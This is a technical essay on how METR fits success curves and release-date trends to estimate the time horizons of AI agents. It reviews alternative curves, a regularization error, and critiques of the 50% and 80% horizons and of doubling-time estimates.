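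The factor of 33 is much larger than the sevenfold gap from the pull requests, but part of it could come from measuring the horizon at 80% success. If the slope of success against human time is 0.3 on internal research work and 0.6 on METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is five times shorter on the internal work even when the 50% horizons are equal. Naam's estimates of METR's horizon are also converted from another index, which adds error.

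The slower growth inside OpenAI matters more for the doubling time because it is evidence about growth on real research tasks. But June to October is a short period. At 3.6 months per doubling, METR's horizon would have grown by only about 1.1 doublings in those four months. If the internal horizon really grew that much but was measured half a doubling too low in October, its apparent doubling time would be almost seven months.

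## Fitting a success curve for each model

By the time METR fits a curve, it has two numbers for each task an agent attempted: the human time, and the share of the agent's attempts that succeeded. The curve from the first section turns these into a horizon. METR writes it with the 50% horizon, h, as one of its two unknowns:

log-odds of success = b × (log₂(h) − log₂(human time))

This is the earlier formula with a = b × log₂(h). METR then looks for the values of h and b that make the agent's actual results most probable, which means maximizing the weighted log-likelihood:

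sum over tasks of w × [s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the curve's predicted chance of success on a task, s is the share of attempts that succeeded, and w is the family weight of 1/√n. The bracket is close to zero when the prediction is good. If the curve gives an agent a 90% chance of success and the agent fails, the bracket is −2.3. If the predicted chance was 99.9%, the bracket is −6.9. The fit therefore penalizes confident mistakes far more than modest ones, which causes most of the trouble with METR's curve.

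METR fits a separate success curve for each agent, so adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of the old ones. Kwa and colleagues call the fit fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks of under a minute and the longer HCAST tasks.

The same two parameters give the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(0.693/b)

With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as before. For any other success rate q, (1/q − 1) replaces the 1/4.

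### The interval around a horizon

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to estimate how much the result would vary with different data. A program draws task families at random from the suite's 80 or so, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It then recomputes the weights and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a lower limit of 1 hour 49 minutes, which means that 2.5% of the resampled suites, those with unusually hard tasks, produced a shorter horizon.

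Resampling task families and tasks matters more than resampling attempts, because attempts at the same task mostly end the same way. If attempts were independent and METR's shared-slope curve were correct, an agent would pass all or fail all of its attempts on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens on 83%. A bootstrap over attempts alone would treat eight attempts at one task as eight independent pieces of evidence, which would make its intervals much too narrow.

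Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for the trend. The interval for the doubling time is narrower than the intervals for individual models' horizons because models tend to pass the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

The bootstrap can't show whether a logistic curve is the right shape, because it fits one to every resampled suite, and an error in the shape affects all of them. The resampled suites also can't contain a task longer than METR's longest.

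### Six failures on easy tasks

A small invented example shows how the curve can go wrong. Suppose a suite has seven task lengths, each four times the last, with 100 unrelated tasks at each length. Two agents attempt every task once, and pass this many:

| Human time | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 100 | 99 |
| 1 minute | 100 | 97 |
| 4 minutes | 99 | 89 |
| 16 minutes | 97 | 67 |
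| 64 minutes | 89 | 33 |
| 4.3 hours | 67 | 11 |
| 17 hours | 33 | 3 |

Now suppose each agent fails six more of the easiest tasks, three at 15 seconds and three at one minute. Fitting METR's curve before and after gives:

| | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 0.70 | 8.5 hours | 130 minutes |
| Stronger agent, six more failures | 0.52 | 9.8 hours | 92 minutes |
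| Weaker agent | 0.69 | 32 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| Weaker agent, six more failures | 0.62 | 29 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

The stronger agent's 50% horizon rose by 15% even though it did worse. On the original curve, its chance of failing a 15-second task is about one in 2,200, so a single such failure lowers the log-likelihood by 7.7. A failure on a 64-minute task lowers it by only 2.2. The fitted curve therefore becomes flatter, which gives failures on short tasks a higher probability. The flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

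Adding the same few failures to both agents slightly lowers the weaker agent's 50% horizon, as it should. The weaker agent has hundreds of results on either side of its horizon, which keep its fitted curve from moving much, but the stronger agent has only one group of tasks beyond its horizon. The measured growth between the two agents rises from 4.0 to 4.3 doublings, which shortens the doubling time by 7%.

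Success on hard tasks can distort the 80% horizon too. Kwa's note on limitations for METR (2026) points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on tasks around its 20% horizon. If the weaker agent passed 13 of the 17-hour tasks instead of three, with no change in its performance on short tasks, its 50% horizon would rise from 32 minutes to 37, but its 80% horizon would fall from 8.0 minutes to 7.3.

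Claude Opus 4.6 behaves like the stronger agent. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, from about 70 minutes to over two hours. The slope implied by the two horizons rose from about 0.4 to more than 0.6. METR tried the same change on the other models, and only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially.

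### The regularization mistake

Until March 2026, METR's published horizons also contained an error that flattened every curve. To fit a curve, METR's program multiplied the log-likelihood by ten, subtracted the square of the slope, and maximized the result. Statisticians call such a penalty regularization, and often use it to avoid fitting noise. Here it pulled slopes towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that human time had no effect on success, which METR had no good reason to expect.

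METR corrected this on 3 March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, though their 80% horizons changed more.

The mistake had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The penalty applied only to the slope, so each fitted curve still had to match the agent's overall success rate. If an agent passes most of the suite, its curve pivots around a point above 50%, so flattening the curve moves the 50% crossing towards longer tasks. If the agent fails most of it, the pivot is below 50% and the crossing moves towards shorter tasks.

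In the invented suite, forcing the slope down from 0.7 to 0.6 lengthens the stronger agent's 50% horizon from 8.5 hours to 9.5 and shortens a one-minute horizon to 56 seconds. A 16-minute horizon, in the exact middle of the range, doesn't change. The 80% horizons fall by 11% for the stronger agent and 26% for the one-minute agent, which matches the pattern METR found.

The mistake therefore made the shortest horizons too short and the longest too long, which made the doubling time slightly too short. Kwa and colleagues had checked in 2025 that regularization had little effect on the long-run trend. That check was sound at the time because o3's horizon was still far below the length of the longest tasks.

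### Other curves for the same results

After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices that might matter. In its note on modelling assumptions, the statistician Alexander Barry fitted about ten alternatives to the same data. Several of them address the problem of easy failures directly:

- One version multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that the curve never promises certainty. Barry took the figure loosely from research in which people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. With this ceiling, a failure on even the easiest task can cost no more than 5.3 units.
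- The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic with one that approaches 100% much more slowly as tasks get shorter.
- Least-squares fits minimize the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates, which limits the influence of any one task.
- The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats failure at a task like a death that becomes more likely as the task goes on.
- Non-parametric methods, such as a rolling average or a spline, assume no particular formula and follow the data more closely.

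The simplest alternative gives all models one slope and lets only their horizons differ.

For Opus 4.6, the results of the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and a factor of two at 80%. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's standard fit, and many gave a longer 80% horizon. METR lists several of these horizons after correcting for noise in the human times, with the percentage change that the correction made. Undoing the correction gives approximate values for the original fits:

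| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

The ceiling makes surprisingly little difference, even though removing the easy failures had cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to nine hours. The model probably fails easy tasks more often than a ceiling of 99.5% allows for. All four 50% horizons are well inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Dropping either the family weights or the SWAA tasks changed horizons by less than 10%.

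### Why one slope for all models did best

Barry tested each curve by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to a model's results on the other families, and predicting the model's success on the missing tasks. Barry left out whole families because, if only a single task were removed, close variants of it would have stayed in the data and made the test too easy.

The shared slope gave the best predictions, whether Barry scored them by squared error or by likelihood. The Weibull curve, one of the non-parametric methods and most of the other logistic versions did nearly as well. Barry had started from the idea that METR's penalty should have pulled slopes towards their average rather than zero. He found that predictions kept improving as he strengthened the penalty, until every model had the same slope.

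A shared slope can work better than separate slopes even if the models' true slopes differ a little. A slope fitted to one model depends heavily on a few surprising results, like the six failures in the invented suite. Sharing a slope across about 20 models averages out most of this noise, though it also removes any real differences between them. The table above implies a shared slope of about 0.58, compared with 0.41 for Opus 4.6 alone.

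Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better on 11. The exception was a score for the quality of the 50% horizons, with every task weighted equally. This is good evidence for sharing a slope, but only for predictions within the suite. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so held-out tasks can't be used to determine which curve is right beyond that length.

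This result is a reason to distrust measures that depend on the slopes of individual models' curves. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses one such measure. It defines a horizon as the task length at which an AI's fitted success curve crosses the curve for human baseliners, who also fail more often on longer tasks. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

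The crossing point is very sensitive to slope. If an AI's log-odds are 2 above the human's on one-minute tasks, and its slope is steeper than the human's by 0.3 per doubling of task length, the curves cross at 2/0.3 = 6.7 doublings, or about 100 minutes. If the AI's slope were 0.1 shallower, they would cross at ten doublings, or 17 hours. The slope in METR's uncorrected fits could easily be off by 0.1 for a single model. Comparing AIs with people is worthwhile, but a drift in fitted slopes is not enough evidence for a doubling time of 1.9 months.

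METR has kept the two-parameter logistic for its published horizons. Kwa would prefer a spline, a flexible curve that could fit easy and hard tasks separately, but gives several reasons for not using one. METR wanted a method people could easily understand, and the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Speed also mattered, because reproducing METR's results takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap. The 80% horizon was also originally an afterthought.

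### Whether the 80% horizons are ten times too long

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten. Moss used item response theory, as BRIDGE does, but split each task's difficulty into a part that rises with human time and a random part.

There are then two ways to define an 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length, easy and hard together. Someone about to give an agent a task of unknown difficulty needs the marginal horizon.

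These can be far apart. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half the tasks of every length are easier than average by 3 units of log-odds, and half are harder by 3. At a length where the agent would pass 80% of average tasks, it passes 99% of the easier ones and 17% of the harder ones, or 58% overall. To pass 80% overall, it needs tasks short enough that its log-odds at average difficulty are 3.4 instead of 1.4. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, these tasks are 3.4 doublings shorter, or about a tenth as long. At 50% there is no gap, because a 95% chance on the easier half and a 5% chance on the harder half average to 50%.

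For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure of 15 minutes looked much more like the typical horizon.

Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to the results on all the tasks at each length, without estimating the difficulty of individual tasks. In the example above, the data would show a success rate of 58%, and the curve would pass near that value. The variation in difficulty is already in the data and makes the fitted curve flatter. Moss's model separates out that variation, so it has to add it back when calculating a marginal horizon.

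Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figure a typical horizon, but maintained that it isn't a marginal one either. The estimates for the model Kwa took to be Opus 4.5 are consistent with that view. METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, which is between Moss's estimates of about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and about five minutes for the marginal one. A two-parameter curve can also miss the true 80% point because it has the wrong shape.

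Barry had built a similar model and agreed that the marginal definition was right, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken bad time estimates for real variation in difficulty. If METR lists a two-hour task at 20 minutes, the task looks like an unusually hard 20-minute task. Barry treated tasks with estimated times separately and calculated horizons only for tasks that people had completed. Moss thought this could explain the difference, and said that any estimate of the 80% horizon from the public data depends heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions.

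So the claim of a tenfold error doesn't hold as a correction to METR's method, but METR's 80% horizons are still much less certain than its 50% ones. Two careful models give 80% horizons that differ by far more than a factor of two, mainly because they treat noisy human times differently.

Moss described the gap between the two definitions as "just a level-shift". The model assumes that difficulty varies equally at every task length, so switching from the typical to the marginal horizon shortens all AI models' 80% horizons by about the same factor. This delays forecasts without changing the doubling time. With steady exponential growth, Moss's average date for an 80% horizon of one month moves from February 2029 to October 2030. If difficulty varied more among longer tasks, the switch would shorten the newest models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', and the marginal horizon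 would double more slowly.

### Effects on the doubling time

Like errors in human times, the choice of curve affects the doubling time only if it shifts some models' horizons more than others. Most of the choices above mainly shift the newest models' horizons, which changes the slope of the recent part of the trend.

For Opus 4.6 the difference can be worked out with the same seven models as before. Only the horizon of Opus 4.6 changes from row to row:

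| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since March 2023 | Doubling time since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the March correction | 14.5 hours | 130 days | 104 days |
| METR's standard logistic | 12 hours | 132 days | 115 days |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 hours | 135 days | 137 days |
| One slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 136 days | 144 days |

The choice of curve changes the three-year doubling time by less than 5%, but it changes the doubling time since April 2025, measured from o3 to Opus 4.6, by almost 40%. Progress since o3 looks clearly faster than the three-year trend with the original fit, and slightly slower with a shared slope. Changing only Opus 4.6's horizon exaggerates this difference a little, because a shared slope also changes o3's horizon, but METR found that the choice of curve generally affects other models less.

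Refitting every model at once gives a similar doubling time for the longer trend. Moss's method estimates each task's difficulty separately and fits ability and growth together, so it differs greatly from METR's two-step method. Assuming steady exponential growth, it gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's own figure for models since 2023 is 131 days, which is also 4.3 months. Moss's interval is too narrow because the method treats human times as exact, but the agreement is strong evidence that the logistic curve isn't producing the trend.

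The reanalysis *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaced METR's logistic curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that a model's success rate never rises as tasks get longer. Its squared error on held-out results was about 8% lower than with the logistic curve. The doubling time rose from 121 to 130 days for the 50% horizon and fell from 121 to 111 days for the 80% horizon.

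The doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons are identical with the logistic curve and 19 days apart with a freer one. The difference is modest, but it is in the direction that failures on easy tasks would produce. If the standard fit lengthens the newest models' 50% horizons and shortens their 80% horizons, it makes growth look too fast at 50% and too slow at 80%.

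## Whether human time measures difficulty for AI evenly

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether each model has its own slope or all share one. Going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task lowers a model's log-odds of success by b, and so does going from ten hours to 20. If some doublings add much more difficulty than others, equal steps up METR's chart represent unequal improvements in the models, and a straight trend line no longer means steady progress.

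The formula for the success curve can drop this assumption by replacing the logarithm of human time with a function of it, f, that may bend:

log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂(human time))

If a still rises by r per month, then near any given horizon

doubling time = b × s / r months

Here s is the slope of f at that horizon, or how much difficulty one more doubling of human time adds. METR's curve sets s to 1 everywhere. Where s is actually smaller, the horizon doubles faster at the same r.

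### Estimating the shape from the data

Nguyen and Fithian estimated f from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Their first fit uses the same spline for every model, and only a differs between models. The spline can bend, but longer tasks never become easier. METR had already tried splines, but they did no better than the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each model. The shape of a shared spline can be estimated from all 26 models' results.

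Their second fit is an item-response model, which gives each task a hidden difficulty with three parts: one that depends on human time through f, one shared by the task's family, and one specific to the task. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, and the model can account for related tasks being hard or easy together without METR's 1/√n weights. It also accounts for the fact that repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian get a success curve by averaging over the possible difficulties of tasks of a given length.

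They then split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, some based on the predicted success rates and others directly on the 50% and 80% horizons. Both new fits beat the shared-slope logistic on all 12. Much of the improvement comes from six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, while for the strongest models the three methods give nearly the same curve. Most individual models have too few results to show a clear difference.

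### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

The estimated f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, the time a task takes people is little help in predicting whether an AI will manage it. Nguyen and Fithian don't explain why f flattens. One possible cause is the time people spent on instructions and submitting answers in short tasks, which would add minutes without making the tasks much harder for an AI.

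The horizons of GPT-4-era models fall in this stretch. The bent curve changes them substantially and moves some outside METR's original 95% intervals.

It also changes what a rise in the horizon means. Growth from three minutes to 30 and growth from 30 minutes to five hours are both tenfold, so they look equally large on METR's chart. To see how different they can be, suppose that a doubling of human time adds only a quarter of the usual difficulty between two and 30 minutes, and that b is 0.6. Three imaginary models would then do this well on one-hour tasks:

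| 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks if every doubling adds equal difficulty | Success with the flat stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 7% | 25% |
| 30 minutes | 35% | 35% |
| 5 hours | 80% | 80% |

With the flat stretch, the first tenfold rise adds ten percentage points and the second adds 45. If the models' log-odds improve by 0.14 a month, as in the earlier calculation for TH1.1, the models take less than four months to cover the first rise and 14 months to cover the second. The doubling time would lengthen from about one month to 4.3 months, even though the models improve at the same pace throughout.

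The flat stretch also makes the start of the recent trend uncertain. Tasks that take humans two minutes and ten minutes are about equally hard for AI, so GPT-4's results can barely distinguish a two-minute horizon from a ten-minute one. Starting from two minutes instead of the 3.5 minutes in TH1.1 would shorten the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, and starting from ten minutes would lengthen it by 30%.

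### An ability scale labelled in minutes

The second fit also gives each model an ability, a in the formula. Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched these abilities to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The match had an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be perfect. If the horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, the rescaled abilities typically differ from METR's horizons by about 14%. Nguyen and Fithian also converted the same abilities into minutes along the bent curve, and the resulting horizons agree visibly less well with METR's.

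METR's method therefore seems to estimate ability well and then convert it into minutes at a constant rate. This works because the method uses a model's results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only a small part of the range. If f had bent more, METR's horizons would have matched the abilities less closely. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if the relation is bent, METR's figures shouldn't be called time horizons, though they may still be a valuable measure of ability.

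On this reading, METR's doubling time is the time AI ability takes to rise by the amount of difficulty that a doubling of human time adds on average. The flat stretch does little to distort this measure of pace, but it makes the time horizons in minutes less accurate, mainly for models from around 2023.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their fits, like METR's, do not use release dates. Ability rises roughly linearly over time, and converting it into human time makes the growth exponential. From 30 minutes up to about a day, the conversion is nearly even, so steady gains in ability produce steady doublings of the horizon. This assumes that METR's human times are correct. An error that grows with task length would change the shape of f, and fitting a better curve could not reveal it.

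### What could happen beyond a day

Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the same relation between difficulty and human time for tasks beyond TH1.1's limit of about 30 hours. They sketch a hypothetical curve that bends again after a day. Tests of a straight-line fit would not reveal such a bend, so they suggest publishing a plot of difficulty against human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks.

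As tasks get longer, each doubling of their length could add less difficulty or more. It might add less if a task takes a month because it contains a lot of routine work. But in his January note for METR, Kwa points out that most months-long work requires people to collaborate, while METR's tasks are self-contained. If long tasks included that collaboration, each doubling might add more difficulty than before.

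Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.1 doublings, or about nine months at TH1.1's rate of 4.3 months per doubling. If each doubling added half as much difficulty, it would take between four and five months, and if each added twice as much, nearly 18. If each doubling across the new suite added just 16% less difficulty, that could explain the reported drop in the doubling time to 3.6 months on TH2 without any acceleration in AI progress.

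### Whether any measure of capability has equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian question the conversion into minutes but treat ability as a sensible scale. In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any scale of AI capability has equal steps. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. But someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores four. The scores show who is probably better, but not by how much.

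Item response theory doesn't remove the problem, because the spacing between models depends on the curve chosen to link ability to success. For Epoch's general index, a logistic curve and a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the benchmark scores almost equally well, but they imply different spacings. Lewis accepts that switching between such curves would leave the broad picture mostly unchanged. His larger objection is that a scale that perfectly measured the ability to answer test questions might still not measure the underlying skill evenly.

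Lewis argues that human time may not avoid this problem, even though an hour is always the same length, because the time a person needs may itself grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. An adult who has memorized the times tables answers a sum far faster than a child who must work it out, and a doctoral student may need a tiny fraction of that adult's time on an advanced exam problem. Yet few people would call the student thousands of times better at maths. Psychological research supports this argument, finding that response times are roughly log-normal and that differences in ability multiply or divide them. The exponential trend on METR's chart could therefore reflect how human working times grow with difficulty, while AI ability rises roughly linearly.

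Lewis also shows that if capability is proportional to the horizon, one version update would count as more progress than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. After METR's March correction, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, and at 80% success the update counts for only 40% as much as all earlier progress. Any exponential trend would also produce this kind of result, because growth over a little more than one doubling time always exceeds all the growth before it.

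Lewis suspects that part of the apparent acceleration in time-horizon growth comes from joining SWAA's short tasks to HCAST's longer ones. If an HCAST task resembles a chain of small actions that must all succeed, small gains in reliability have a much larger effect on it. Raising the success rate of each action from 98% to 99% lifts success on a chain of 50 from 36% to 61%. Steady improvement would therefore look slow on SWAA and fast on HCAST.

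This may help explain why the trend since 2023 is steeper than the one since 2019. It is a weaker explanation for the faster growth since 2024, because GPT-3.5 had already passed 95% of SWAA tasks before 2023. Nearly all the measured progress after that was on HCAST and RE-Bench, which are on the same side of the join.

### Why hours can still be a useful unit

METR's best answer is that equal steps in the horizon were never meant to represent equal gains in capability. Kwa defends the horizon as an intuitive way to compare AI with people, and thinks the slope of the long-run trend and the date it reaches one month matter more than any single model's horizon. An employer can use the trend to estimate when AI will complete week-long projects, even if going from one day to two and from two to four are unequal gains in capability. The estimate depends on the trend in task length continuing,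 which later measurements can check.

Human time also lets people compare very different tasks. Toby Ord calls it a common currency in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) and takes the clear trend as a sign that the horizon measures something real. A commenter on Lewis's essay adds that even temperature has no obviously natural scale for every purpose. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, yet engineers use thermometers successfully because they check the predictions they make from the readings.

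The appropriate scale can depend on the user. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers who work with coding agents. One checks the agent's work at fixed intervals and wants it to be right more often, up to a maximum of 100%. The other wants the agent to handle the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. Cheap models eventually become almost as good as the most expensive ones for the first engineer, because both approach 100%, while the gap keeps growing for the second. The paper shows both outcomes using the same METR trend.

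Lewis's argument is therefore a good reason not to say that AI becomes twice as capable every four months, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the length of tasks AI completes with a 50% success rate doubles in that period. He would add that task length is only weakly related to usefulness. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

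### A constant chance of failing each minute

Ord's 2025 paper offers a reason why longer tasks should be harder at all. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that a person would need. Its success rate then falls by half each time the task grows by a fixed length, just as half of a radioactive substance decays in each half-life:

chance of success = (1/2)^(human time / h)

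The half-life is the 50% horizon, h. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of finishing one eight-hour day of work and a 25% chance of finishing two. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two.

At any chosen level of success, the horizon then doubles every seven months only if the failure rate per human-minute halves every seven months. METR's matching trends at 50% and 80% fit this account. Under it, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

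Ord found that the half-life curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the third that the half-life curve predicts. Later results fit less well. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon under METR's standard curve and about a fifth under the shared-slope curve.

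People didn't follow the half-life rule even in the original data. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate would give them a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI at recovering from mistakes. He also warned that the graph mixed people of different skill, which could produce the same pattern.

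### Evidence for a falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate stays constant during a task by fitting Weibull curves, which allow it to change. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and 0.37 for people. An agent that had survived the early part of a task therefore seemed less likely to fail in the next minute. Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis.

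The revision has little effect on the doubling time. Hamilton found no link between a model's overall strength and the shape parameter, so better models mainly had lower failure rates throughout. If the shape stays constant, the horizon doubles at the same pace at every success rate.

The choice of curve matters much more for the length of horizons at very high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve. The data don't show which curve is right, since each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models Hamilton compared.

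### Why one success curve cannot reveal what happens within a task

METR's success curve compares different tasks, so a failure rate that falls with task length doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and eight hours on easy ones, and that half the tasks of every length are hard. It would succeed on 36% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Lengthening tasks from zero to four hours removes 64% of its successes, but lengthening them from four to eight hours removes only 30% of the remainder, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall, even though it is constant on each task.

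Ord anticipated this in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any logistic success curve with a slope of up to 0.69 per doubling, which includes METR's typical 0.6, could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The same curve could also come from rates that rise or fall during each task, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks. In one simulation, Zhao made every task's failure rate constant, and a Weibull fit still gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for the best AI models.

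Repeated attempts at the same task supply some of the missing information. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for their average. The curve for succeeding on both of two attempts should therefore be the ordinary success curve shifted toward shorter tasks by one doubling of human time. The shift is larger if failure rates fall during tasks and smaller if they rise.

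Zhao measured this shift in METR's data and found no evidence of falling rates within tasks, because no model's 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling. For all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes on TH1, the interval lay entirely below one doubling, which suggests rising rates. On TH1.1, nine of the ten such models had intervals entirely below one doubling, but none of them did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

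Attempts launched together might share a fault, which would make their results agree and the shift look too small, so Zhao also ran the comparison using only attempts from different batches. The interval still lay below one for all five models on TH1, but for only three of the five models with enough data on TH1.1. The calculation also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm.

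Even a reliable shift below one would have two possible explanations. Agents might make mistakes that compound as they work, or the difficulty of tasks for AI might grow faster than the time people need to complete them. To tell these apart, Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several lengths and running an agent on each version many times.

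## Fitting the trend across release dates

Once METR has a horizon for each model, it fits a second line, this time against the calendar. It keeps only the frontier models and fits

log₂(horizon) = c + v × release date

Here v is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/v. Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to 12 models, from GPT-2 to o3, and dated each model's release to the day its developer announced it. They used ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points, measured in doublings. Every model counts equally, however uncertain its horizon. Giving the more precise horizons extra weight made little difference in 2025, when no frontier model was near the top of the suite.

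The success curves don't use release dates, so they can't make the horizons fall on a straight line over time. But errors in the curves carry over to the trend line. An error that grows with task length appears as growth over time, and a range of task lengths with unusually easy tasks looks like a period of fast progress. Testing more models wouldn't average out either error.

METR computes its confidence intervals for the doubling time by resampling tasks and attempts but not models, so the intervals don't account for chance in which few models companies released during the period.

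### The published figures

| Source | Models in the fit | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to April 2025 | TH1 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2023 to April 2025 | TH1 without SWAA | 172 days | – |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to November 2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 |
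| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to November 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | – |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – |
| Moss, February 2026 | Up to GPT-5.2 | TH1.1 | 4.3 months | 3.7–5.1 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Includes 2026 models | TH2 | 3.6 months | – |

In an outside analysis of METR's data, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026, *The Customer Is the Builder*) found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, which agrees with the 131 days.

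The doubling time of 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues, about 110 days, is shorter than TH1.1's figure for models since 2023 but longer than its figure for models since 2024. Whether it counts as a speed-up therefore depends on which older figure it is compared with, even before accounting for the change of task suite.

### Where the line starts

On TH1, the estimated doubling time falls from 196 days to 165 and then to 109 as the start of the fit moves from 2019 to 2023 and then 2024. These windows overlap, and the last contains few models, but the pattern suggests that growth sped up. If horizons had grown at a steady rate since 2019, a later start would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't shift it in any particular direction.

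The drop also depends on a pause in 2023. On TH1.1, the first GPT-4, from March of that year, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November version has one of 3.6. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes two years later. The horizon doubled every 151 days between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, but every 116 days if the measurement starts with the November version, because that period excludes the pause and includes the catch-up growth after it. Someone who chooses the start date after looking at the chart can easily choose the end of a pause.

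Doubling times estimated from a short window can be unstable, as the estimates for 2024 show. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about three months in an early analysis of that year's models, and 143 days with their full suite. Greenblatt (2025), in the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025.

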